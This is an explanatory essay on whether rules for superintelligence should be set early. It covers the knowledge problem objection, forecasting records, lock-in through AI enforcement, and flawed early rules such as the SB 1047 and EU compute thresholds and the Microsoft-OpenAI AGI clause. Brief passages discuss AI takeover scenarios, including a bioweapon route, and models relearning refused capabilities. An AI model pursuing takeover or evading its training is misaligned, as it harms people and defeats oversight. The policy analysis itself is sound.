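# Should the governance of superintelligence be decided in advance? The knowledge problem objection and the replies to it

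## What does it mean to decide the governance of superintelligence in advance?

The governance of superintelligence is the set of laws, treaties, institutions and company commitments that would settle who may build AI systems far more capable than people, what those systems may do, and who shares in the gains. Some people want the main rules in place before anyone builds such a system, because they expect too little time to deliberate afterwards. Their opponents answer that nobody yet knows enough to write the rules well, and that a mistake now may be impossible to undo.

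Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the wording varies slightly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write of AI "vastly better than humans", without specifying the best humans. Transformative AI is a looser idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that excelled at scientific research and little else could be transformative without being a superintelligence. Such a transition may therefore happen before superintelligence exists, and a rule that takes effect only when superintelligence appears may come too late for it.

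### Why time might run short

The best-known picture of a transition too fast for deliberation comes from the research group Forethought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine that every discovery and upheaval from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

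The trouble is that technology would speed up while elections, treaty talks and the education of ministers kept roughly their old pace. If everything sped up tenfold together, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the story, in which the same century of technology arrives at its ordinary pace but every person is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

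MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a speed-up because the research effort of AI systems is growing much faster than that of humans. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, the product of a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running the models and a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available to run them. While AI contributes little to research, this growth has little effect on total research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers do, the total begins to grow at something like the AI rate. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold. Their conservative scenario, in which AI effort grows only fivefold a year, gives a rise of about ten-million-fold. They then allow for slow experiments, drug trials and scarce laboratory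 equipment, and still think the compressed century is more likely than not.

The most doubtful step is the one from research effort to a changed society. Dean Ball, an analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he put the odds of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. Yet he expects a shortage of computing power to hold back automated research for at least five years, and he points out that physical equipment is replaced slowly, with some US nuclear submarines not due to retire until the 2050s. This is a fair objection to the tenfold figure, at least for armies and factories. It weakens the case for hurry less, because a smaller figure would still support that case. For example, a treaty that takes six years to negotiate would come too late if its subject changed beyond recognition in three.

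Rule-makers have to act while a decision can still change the outcome, and that window can close long before the problem arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Anyone who wants a say in how states divide up the solar system's resources may have to speak up well before the first mining robot is launched.

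### Why a mistake might last

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can realistically change an arrangement any longer, whether it is good or bad. The definition includes "realistically" because the rulers of such a society might be able to change it but never want to, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Past arrangements seldom lasted like that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire stood for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Other regimes changed because a leader died, a new technology spread rival ideas, or the army stopped obeying. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let a determined government overcome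 all of these threats.

The government would first need a lasting record of the values it wants to preserve. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a case they never imagined. An AI system that had learned the constitution thoroughly, including its hard cases, could answer such questions, and engineers could store that system exactly. If they keep many copies and repair any that differ from the majority, the chance that random damage alters the record falls exponentially with the number of copies. Storing the copies on several continents would protect the record from any local disaster.

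The values also need someone to carry them out. Human officials age, die, change their minds and want things of their own. AI systems doing the same work need not, but they would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might shift their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the original system from storage and having it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

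The last danger is disruption by rivals or rebels. Finnveden and colleagues assume a government or alliance that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so no foreign army could defeat it. It could also police its population with AI systems that never desert, so mutiny would not bring it down either.

The authors claim that all this is feasible but say little about whether it is likely. They are confident that a society could store its values and defend itself against disruption. They are less sure about the staffing, because they have no argument ruling out every source of drift, and because it requires engineers to give an AI system the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. With those reservations, they are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it were willing to stagnate.

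Lock-in could also happen in stages. A government that can secure its position for 10 years may use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure 40 more, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book confuses a takeover by one immortal power with decentralised competition that settles on whichever values are fittest. The distinction matters here because someone's choice could make a rule endure only under a takeover.

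The argument supports both sides of the debate over when to set rules. AI enforcement would preserve a foolish early rule as reliably as a wise one, which is what opponents of early rules fear most. It would also preserve whatever rules an unprepared government had improvised in a crisis.

### What people can decide early

"Deciding in advance" covers several quite different acts, and they call for very different amounts of foresight.

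A prohibition requires its supporters to judge a great deal in advance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed in September 2026, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people over a broad range of tasks is a far lower bar than being much better than the best of them at nearly everything, and Ball thought in 2025 that AI was arguably already better than the average human in many areas. The ban might well cover systems that its drafters never had in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, sets the bar higher,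 at AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. But then inspectors would need some way to tell, before a company finishes building a system, that it will clear that bar. Supporters of either ban must also judge that the danger outweighs the benefits that would be lost.

A more modest approach is to agree on a trigger, a sign that others will recognise when it comes, and possibly leave open what happens next. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now that the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, will count as having begun once AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. Setting a trigger mostly requires knowledge about measurement, and even that is not trivial. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, but whether this is close to half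 of the researchers' labour depends on how one counts labour.

Deciding in advance how to divide power or wealth takes little technical knowledge. Suppose the United States and China each promise, before either has superintelligence, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Either side might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, however the technology works. But the bargain does require that neither side knows who will win, because a side that knew it would win would have little reason to sign.

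People can also settle a procedure in advance, specifying who will decide and how, and leave the decision itself open. One option MacAskill and Moorhouse mention is to require United Nations approval before anyone claims or uses resources in space. People could adopt such a rule without knowing which claims deserve approval, but they would have to trust the United Nations to judge well, and quickly enough, in conditions that no international body has faced before.

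Investing in capacity requires the least foresight. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to recruit experts, set up secure testing and information-sharing, and design flexible legal powers, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They admit that even this relies on predictions that transformative AI may arrive and that it would have both military and civilian uses. If progress stalls, taxpayers will have lost some money, but AI companies will have lost very little.

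Real proposals combine these kinds of early decision. Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency and a pause on advanced AI development alongside their ban. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory testing now and accepts that more aggressive regulation may be necessary if AI systems become more of a threat. One can also consistently support some kinds of early decision and reject others, as Winter and Bullock do.

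### Early, hurried and leisurely rules

An early rule is one that people adopt before the systems it governs exist, or before anyone understands them. Its makers have time but lack facts. A hurried rule comes after the systems or a crisis have appeared. Its makers have at least some of the facts, but only days or months to make sense of them under pressure. A leisurely rule also comes after the facts are in, but its makers have years to study them, argue and correct themselves. Road traffic law developed this way, over decades of experience with cars and crashes.

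The knowledge problem objection, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that an early rule will build today's guesses into future institutions. In Ball's example, future AI models may acquire new skills either because engineers let them process far more text at once or because the models revise their own internal parameters as they work. He thinks governance would not have to change much in the first case. In the second, the system that officials tested in January may differ from the one people are using in June. Nobody knows which will happen, so a detailed rule written today would have to rest on a guess. Once the rule is in force, companies and agencies organise themselves around it, which makes a wrong guess hard to reverse; regulation, in Ball's phrase, "invites path dependency". The fear is that the rule-makers will bring about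 the world they meant to prevent. Ball makes an exception for problems that people can already define well, such as the threat that quantum computers pose to today's encryption.

The main reply is that those who wait so they can take their time over a rule will end up writing it in a hurry, because little time may be left once the facts are plain. Rob Wiblin suggested to Ball in an interview that governments that wait until a risk has arrived might act too late, whereas an early rule gives people a chance to see how it works and revise it. Winter and Bullock are sceptical of early regulation and think governments have historically been terrible at predicting technology. But they grant that competent institutions take years to build, and they warn that an unprepared government might end up "harming industry without helping the public". On this view, an early rule only has to be better than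 one made in a panic, which is much easier than getting it right.

Both sides would choose the leisurely rule if they could. They disagree about which of the three kinds of rule will be available. If the facts become clear a decade before it is too late to act, the objection is clearly right and it makes sense to wait. If they become clear only a few months before, the choice is between acting in ignorance and acting in haste, and defenders of the objection have to show that ignorance is worse. The answer may differ from one decision to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the transition. Sometimes an early rule can also give people more time to make a later one. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, so that people have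 longer to work out how to govern what lies there.

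## What is the knowledge problem, and does it apply to rules as well as plans?

The knowledge problem is that the people who make a rule lack the knowledge they need to make it well, and may have no way of getting it. Opponents of early rules for AI usually trace the idea to Friedrich Hayek, but they also use arguments from the philosopher Karl Popper and from David Collingridge. Each of the three described a different kind of ignorance, and waiting does not remove all three kinds.

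### Three arguments under one name

"The Use of Knowledge in Society" (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning. To decide how much tin each factory should have, a ministry would need to know what every user does with tin, what each could use instead, and how much trouble the change would cause. That knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", as Hayek puts it in a 
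passage quoted by the economist Daron Acemoglu in Project Syndicate. Much of it would never reach the ministry even if everyone wanted to help. For example, a shipping agent who knows which steamer is about to leave half empty has to act on this today, and no statistic records it. Prices avoid this problem. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why.

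Popper wrote about knowledge that nobody has yet. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends on the second step, which holds because predicting a discovery in detail amounts to making it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friend asks what a wheel is, the man explains, and so has already invented it. Popper still allowed more limited predictions, such as that a country cannot put tariffs on food and bring down the cost of living at the same time.

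In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could not foresee suburbs, traffic jams and smog.

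Neither Hayek, Popper nor Collingridge concluded that a government should wait for the facts before acting. Waiting does not reduce the ignorance that Hayek described, because a ministry in 2040 will find it just as hard to collect what millions of people know. His argument therefore counts against central direction at any date. Waiting does help with the kind of ignorance Popper described, at least for the inventions that have arrived by then, but he recommended small reforms that people watch closely and correct when they go wrong. Collingridge's dilemma counts against delay as much as against haste, and he advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

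### Dean Ball's version

Ball drew on these ideas in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. His premise is that nobody yet knows the shape of the technology or its economics. AI companies might sell a commodity, as utilities do, or they might resemble Standard Oil. He thinks an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem for everyone else, and that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, might be a good protection against one. A safety rule that made such models harder to release could then strengthen the companies that people ought to fear. But he adds that open source might turn out to be terrible, in which case the same rule would presumably have been wise.

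Ball also sets a high standard of proof. He would bet in financial markets on his picture of the future, but he does not want to impose a policy on millions of people when he is only 60 or 70% confident in that picture. This standard seems right for a burdensome rule that would be hard to repeal, but it is too strict for a rule that imposes little burden, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms even though a fire is far less than 60% likely.

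He then argues that AGI will change government itself. Today's institutions are admittedly ageing and slow, and he sees little point in working hard to adapt them to AGI when it may soon make better ones possible. This is the weakest part of his case. If AI does remake government, whoever controls the strongest systems in the meantime will have a large say in how, and a government that has waited to see which designs become possible may no longer be able to choose among them.

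Ball's clearest example involves continual learning. Suppose someone puts an AI system in control of a type of construction machine that never appeared in its training data. A person in the cab would find the brake and the steering wheel and learn the rest by trial and error. In 2025, Ball was confident that the best model he knew could not do this well without a lot of special engineering, but he saw two ways later models might.

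The first is a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once). Ball imagines one of 50 million tokens, or word fragments. The model would record what it had tried on the machine and consult that record at every step. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, would stay the same. The second is a new algorithm that lets the model update its own weights with what it learns as it works.

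Ball does not discuss the consequences, but several are easy to work out. If the weights stay fixed, every customer starts from the same model, and whatever a copy learns afterwards is stored in a file that somebody can read or delete. If the weights change, a million copies gradually become a million different models. One customer's copy might relearn something dangerous that the developer had trained it to refuse, and no file would show when that happened. A licence obtained once, before release, would be worth little, so regulators would have to monitor models in use or limit what they may learn.

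Still, Ball described both branches in advance, and a legislature could do the same. It could require fresh tests whenever a model's weights have changed by more than a stated amount. A duty to report serious accidents would make sense on either branch. Ball agrees that some measures are good on both, and Wiblin, summarising the interview, says Ball favours "robust" interventions that people are unlikely to regret. The main difficulty is writing rules for forks that nobody has thought of yet.

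### What Ball changed in 2026

By February 2026, AI models were helping to build their successors. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball asks what policymakers should do about it. He still opposes binding standards for safety or security, because he still doubts that a group of officials could write good ones and thinks they would probably make practice worse. But his view of the danger has changed. In 2025 he did not think fully automated research was especially close. He now sees a real possibility, though not the most likely one, that superintelligence will arrive within months, or at most a couple of years, of the start of automated research.

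Ball also proposes that independent private bodies, under federal oversight, verify AI companies' claims. Laws in California and New York, including one he supported after opposing a broader predecessor, require large AI developers to write down how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but nobody verifies that they do what they have written. Ball compares this to a world in which Walmart had to publish its accounts but there were no auditors.

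This approach holds up fairly well against the knowledge problem, because a verifier only needs to know whether a company has kept its promises, not which safeguards are best. Ball described something similar in 2025, when he was "about 65% to 70% happy" with the idea. By 2026 he expected the right time for it to come within a year or two.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, uses the knowledge problem to argue against schemes that rely on verifiers. Verifiers would need licences, access to company secrets, the power to withdraw a certificate, and legal categories precise enough to audit. If those categories don't match what AI can do, auditors will face the same problem that legislators did. Stout is discussing a more ambitious scheme, in which governments set safety goals and verifiers certify whole systems against them, but companies' own promises also need interpreting.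 Within a day of one OpenAI release in February, a campaign group accused the company of breaking the California law by departing from its own safety policy. Ball points out that no trusted institution existed to settle the dispute.

Ball's later writing adds objections that have little to do with ignorance. In *2023*, another 2026 essay on Hyperdimensional, he argues that deciding what values an AI system should hold is a form of expression, which the American constitution protects from government control. In a June essay excerpted in Willison (2026), he complains that each week a release is delayed shortens the few months in which a company can recover the model's costs. He has since announced, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he has joined the company to build a team on frontier AI policy, so he now has a professional stake in the answer.

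### The objection in five premises

Neither Ball nor anyone else has to hold the objection in exactly this form, but something like the following seems necessary if it is to show that governments should wait:

1. A good rule for superintelligence requires knowledge of how the systems will work, who will control them and how people will use them.
2. Nobody has that knowledge now, and nobody can get it before the systems exist.
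3. A rule that people make without it will probably do harm.
4. Once the rule is in force, people will find it hard to change.
5. If governments wait, they will be able to make a better rule later, and nothing irreparable will happen in the meantime.

Opponents of early rules seldom state the last premise, but their conclusion does not follow without it, since a poor early rule could still be better than a worse later one or a catastrophe. Popper's argument supports the claim that nobody can get the knowledge in time, and Collingridge's supports the claim that rules and technologies become hard to change. None of the three offers an argument that supports the last premise, and Collingridge's argument counts against it.

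Some ill-informed rules do nothing, so it is too quick to claim that such a rule will probably do harm. If a law covers only models with some technical feature and engineers abandon that feature, the law will no longer apply to anything, and the main loss is that people may think it protects them. The open-source example is more serious because the rule would push the industry in the wrong direction. We would need to look at the historical record to find out how often each happens and how hard rules are to repeal.

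### Rules need less knowledge than plans

Hayek would have rejected the first premise for a large class of rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he contrasted the Highway Code with an official who orders people where to drive. The author of the code does not know where anyone is going and does not need to. Hayek counted this ignorance as a merit, because people cannot write a rule to help their friends if they cannot foresee whom it will help. He wanted the state to act by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could plan around them. He also accepted bans on certain poisonous substances and limits on working hours, as long as the benefits exceeded the costs.

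The objection counts most against rules that direct the technology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* goes further and concludes that no level of government can regulate AI effectively, because regulators lack "the knowledge necessary to determine what AI should become". They surely do, but a law that makes companies pay for the damage their systems cause, or report accidents, does not determine what AI should become. A law that prescribed a training method or listed the permitted uses of AI would come much closer to doing so. Stout, who is also suspicious of broad oversight, still asks for "clear rules of the road around specific forms of misuse", which is almost Hayek's own example.

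This defence of early rules has limits. The Highway Code works because the people who wrote it had seen roads and cars. Even a very general law needs terms that will still refer to something definite when the law is applied. "The company whose system caused the harm" may not identify a definite company if a customer's copy of the system has been rewriting its own weights for a year. General wording also leaves more for a judge to decide later. That helps when the judge has better information than the legislature had and enough time to use it, but a fast transition might not allow the time.

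Rules that only attach consequences to harm also fail where a disaster would leave nobody to pay damages or nobody to collect them. Ball recognises this, and mocked the argument that a terrorist who starts a pandemic is the one liable for it by saying that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. In such cases a rule has to apply before the harm occurs, so whoever writes it must judge which systems are dangerous. A ban on superintelligence is general in form, since it applies to everyone, but it still rests on a very large judgement of fact.

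Acemoglu reads Hayek's 1945 essay as a case for decentralisation in general, and points out that a few corporations now do much of the centralising. He can easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. If central direction is bad because no single mind has the relevant knowledge, it is also bad when a company does it. Acemoglu concludes that protecting decentralisation may now require regulation.

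This is a good reply to anyone who cites Hayek in favour of leaving the largest AI companies alone, but it does not show that a regulator would direct AI better than those companies do. It supports rules that keep power spread out, such as competition law, more than rules that tell companies what to build. Even rules of the first kind need some guess about where power will collect, and Ball's doubts about open source are doubts about this kind of guess.

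### How well people have foreseen AI

The second premise, that nobody can know in time, can be partly tested against recorded forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

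Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more favorable results for forecasters. It covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI and were unusually worried about it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026 | Todd |
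| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd himself) | 94% by September | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
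| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

On the whole, these forecasters predicted test scores better than what the scores would mean for business and politics. This supports Ball's argument, which was more about the shape and economics of the technology than its raw ability. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

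People were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini had asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could have made more than half of the respondents right. Forecasts can become outdated quickly, too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster finds that a mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could handle already seemed too cautious by early March.

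Most of the wrong forecasts predicted too little progress, too late. People can correct for a bias when they know its direction, so this is a milder ignorance than the kind Popper described. Todd traces many of his own errors to early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last and often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and his forecasts improved. The bias also matters for the timing of rules, because officials who plan to wait until the facts are clear should expect the facts, and perhaps the last chance to act on them, to come sooner than their advisers say.

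A cautious statistician might not rely too heavily on this pattern of underestimates, because the misses are not independent. Ten forecasts that all assumed a slower trend are closer to one mistake than to ten. An older record also counts against the pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back after six years at a survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, and finds the pace they predicted "just right" overall. And a drafter who knows only that progress will be faster than people expect still does not know whether models will learn by changing their weights.

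### Ignorance does not make waiting safe

Two bloggers had the central argument about the fifth premise in March 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring, and that people are now in the same position with AI. He argued that every detailed story about the future is unlikely, including those that end in extinction. He recommended "radical agnosticism" and thought society should go ahead with AI while people worked on making it safer.

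The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Total ignorance gives no reason to put the chance of disaster near zero. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen next.

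Alexander is right about the inference, but his reply does not refute Cowen's second argument, that no one can choose to stay in the familiar world. Cowen held that the long quiet period in which Americans had grown up was ending anyway and that rivals such as China would not stop, so the results of a halt would also be unknown. Together, the two posts suggest that neither action nor inaction is safe by default, so someone who wants to wait has to argue that waiting is safe, just as someone who wants a rule has to argue for the rule.

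Ball does offer such an argument in *2023*, and he takes it from Hayek. He writes that knowledge about how to make advanced chips is spread across the staff of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and no employee has all of it. A superintelligence could not work it out from first principles any more than a ministry could. It also could not look at a dry planet about to gain an atmosphere and say exactly where the rivers would run in 50 years. It would have to experiment and wait like everyone else, so Ball concludes that it would fail if it tried to take over the world. He adds that if he thought an AI system could master molecular engineering overnight, he too would support a ban on AI development.

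The argument is serious, but it is a forecast about what superintelligence will be unable to do, even though its author holds that nobody yet knows what form the technology will take. It may also overestimate what a takeover would require. A reader replied under the essay that a takeover would not require predicting rivers and might need only ordinary politics, many factories and a biological weapon.

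One can also accept nearly everything in the objection about ignorance and still want governments to act early. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy paper by the research organisation RAND that starts from the same uncertainty about the path to superintelligence and recommends spending money now to keep options open. RAND wants the government to be able to see who has how much computing power, and to have crisis plans and ways of verifying agreements not yet negotiated. These measures require far less foresight than a rule about what a superintelligence may do.

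## Have early rules for advanced AI rested on mistaken assumptions?

Several early rules for advanced AI have needed correction within a few years. The clearest cases are the thresholds that Californian and European legislators chose for large models, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic's safety policy, and the definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill. We can learn from these cases how early rules fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because few people write about a threshold that works.

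### Thresholds in law

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The drafters assumed that any model dangerous enough to regulate would be expensive to train.

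Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he doubted this. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the best American chatbots on many tests, and reported that the final training run cost $5.576 million.

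DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million Nvidia chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and earlier experiments with designs and data, so $6 million would be far too little to start a leading AI company. But these omissions matter much less for SB 1047, because the bill's $100 million threshold also covered only the computation used in training, at market prices. V3's training cost was about one-eighteenth of that threshold, so the bill would not have covered it.

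V3 was also trained with far less computation than the bill's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active weight for each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion weights active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, was an exception before DeepSeek. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the bill would not have covered a leading American model that was already on sale when the legislature voted.

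This doesn't prove that V3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was dangerous, and a threshold that exempts a harmless model is working as intended. The drafters were also thinking of future models, and the most capable models did keep getting more expensive. But the drafters mistakenly used cost as a measure of capability while the cost of any given capability was falling fast.

An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That wording would have kept up with the technology, but a small company would have struggled to tell whether the law applied to it. Amendments removed that wording and added the cost floor. SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the cost test, kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to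 check, but it is only another stand-in for danger, and a small company with a very capable model could escape those duties.

According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risks, and the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission assumed that an AI system has a purpose, such as screening job applicants, and that officials can judge the risk from that purpose, but a language model has no single purpose. The officials could have known this but did not see how much it would matter. OpenAI had put GPT-3 on the market ten months before the proposal, and people were already using it to write advertisements, computer code and poems.

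Under the final Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, it was just below the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

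A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Companies buy more computing power every year, so a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. Engineers also learn to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needs about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, and the threshold no longer covers the kind of model it was chosen to catch. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most tests with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computation, which put it well under the European threshold.

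Raising the threshold would solve the first problem but make the second worse. Governments have mostly worried about the first. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with some way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

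The Commission did not need a new law to change the number. Legislators expected it to become outdated, so they gave the Commission power to change it by delegated act, and also to designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. Their successors were slow to use these powers. A fixed review date might have helped, but it is hard to see what else better drafting could have added.

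The choice to regulate models instead of companies is harder to undo, because a delegated act cannot change it. In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should instead apply to the companies that spend the most on AI research. Regulating models made more sense in 2023, when companies mostly trained a model once and then sold access to it. A company can now make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer. Some dangers, such as careless security, also come from the company as a whole.

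### The clause that ended when AGI began

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a 2019 agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The agreement therefore depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI announced that it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". It could then license earlier technology to pay for computing power without selling AGI, which it expected to transform the world.

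OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work such as plumbing counts. This vagueness hardly matters in a mission statement, but it mattered in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, who had opposing interests in how AGI was defined. The arrival of AGI would free OpenAI from the licence, while Microsoft would keep its rights until then. Both companies had assumed that AGI would come as a recognisable event, and that they could settle later how to recognise it.

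OpenAI and Microsoft first tried a financial definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement they had made the year before, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This definition was easier to apply than the charter's, but it measured profitability rather than capability. A system might outperform people at almost every job and still earn little because several rivals sold one just as good, while a merely useful system with no competitors might earn the whole sum. Somebody would also still have had to make a forecast, because the definition depended on what the systems were *able* to earn.

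In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a procedure in which an independent panel of experts would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed the declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition and process had not changed.

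Two months later they abandoned the idea. Since April 27, 2026, Microsoft has had a non-exclusive licence that runs through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the clause no longer applies.

The companies narrowly avoided having to apply the October terms. OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under those terms, a panel would have had to rule on a question that seven years of negotiation had not settled.

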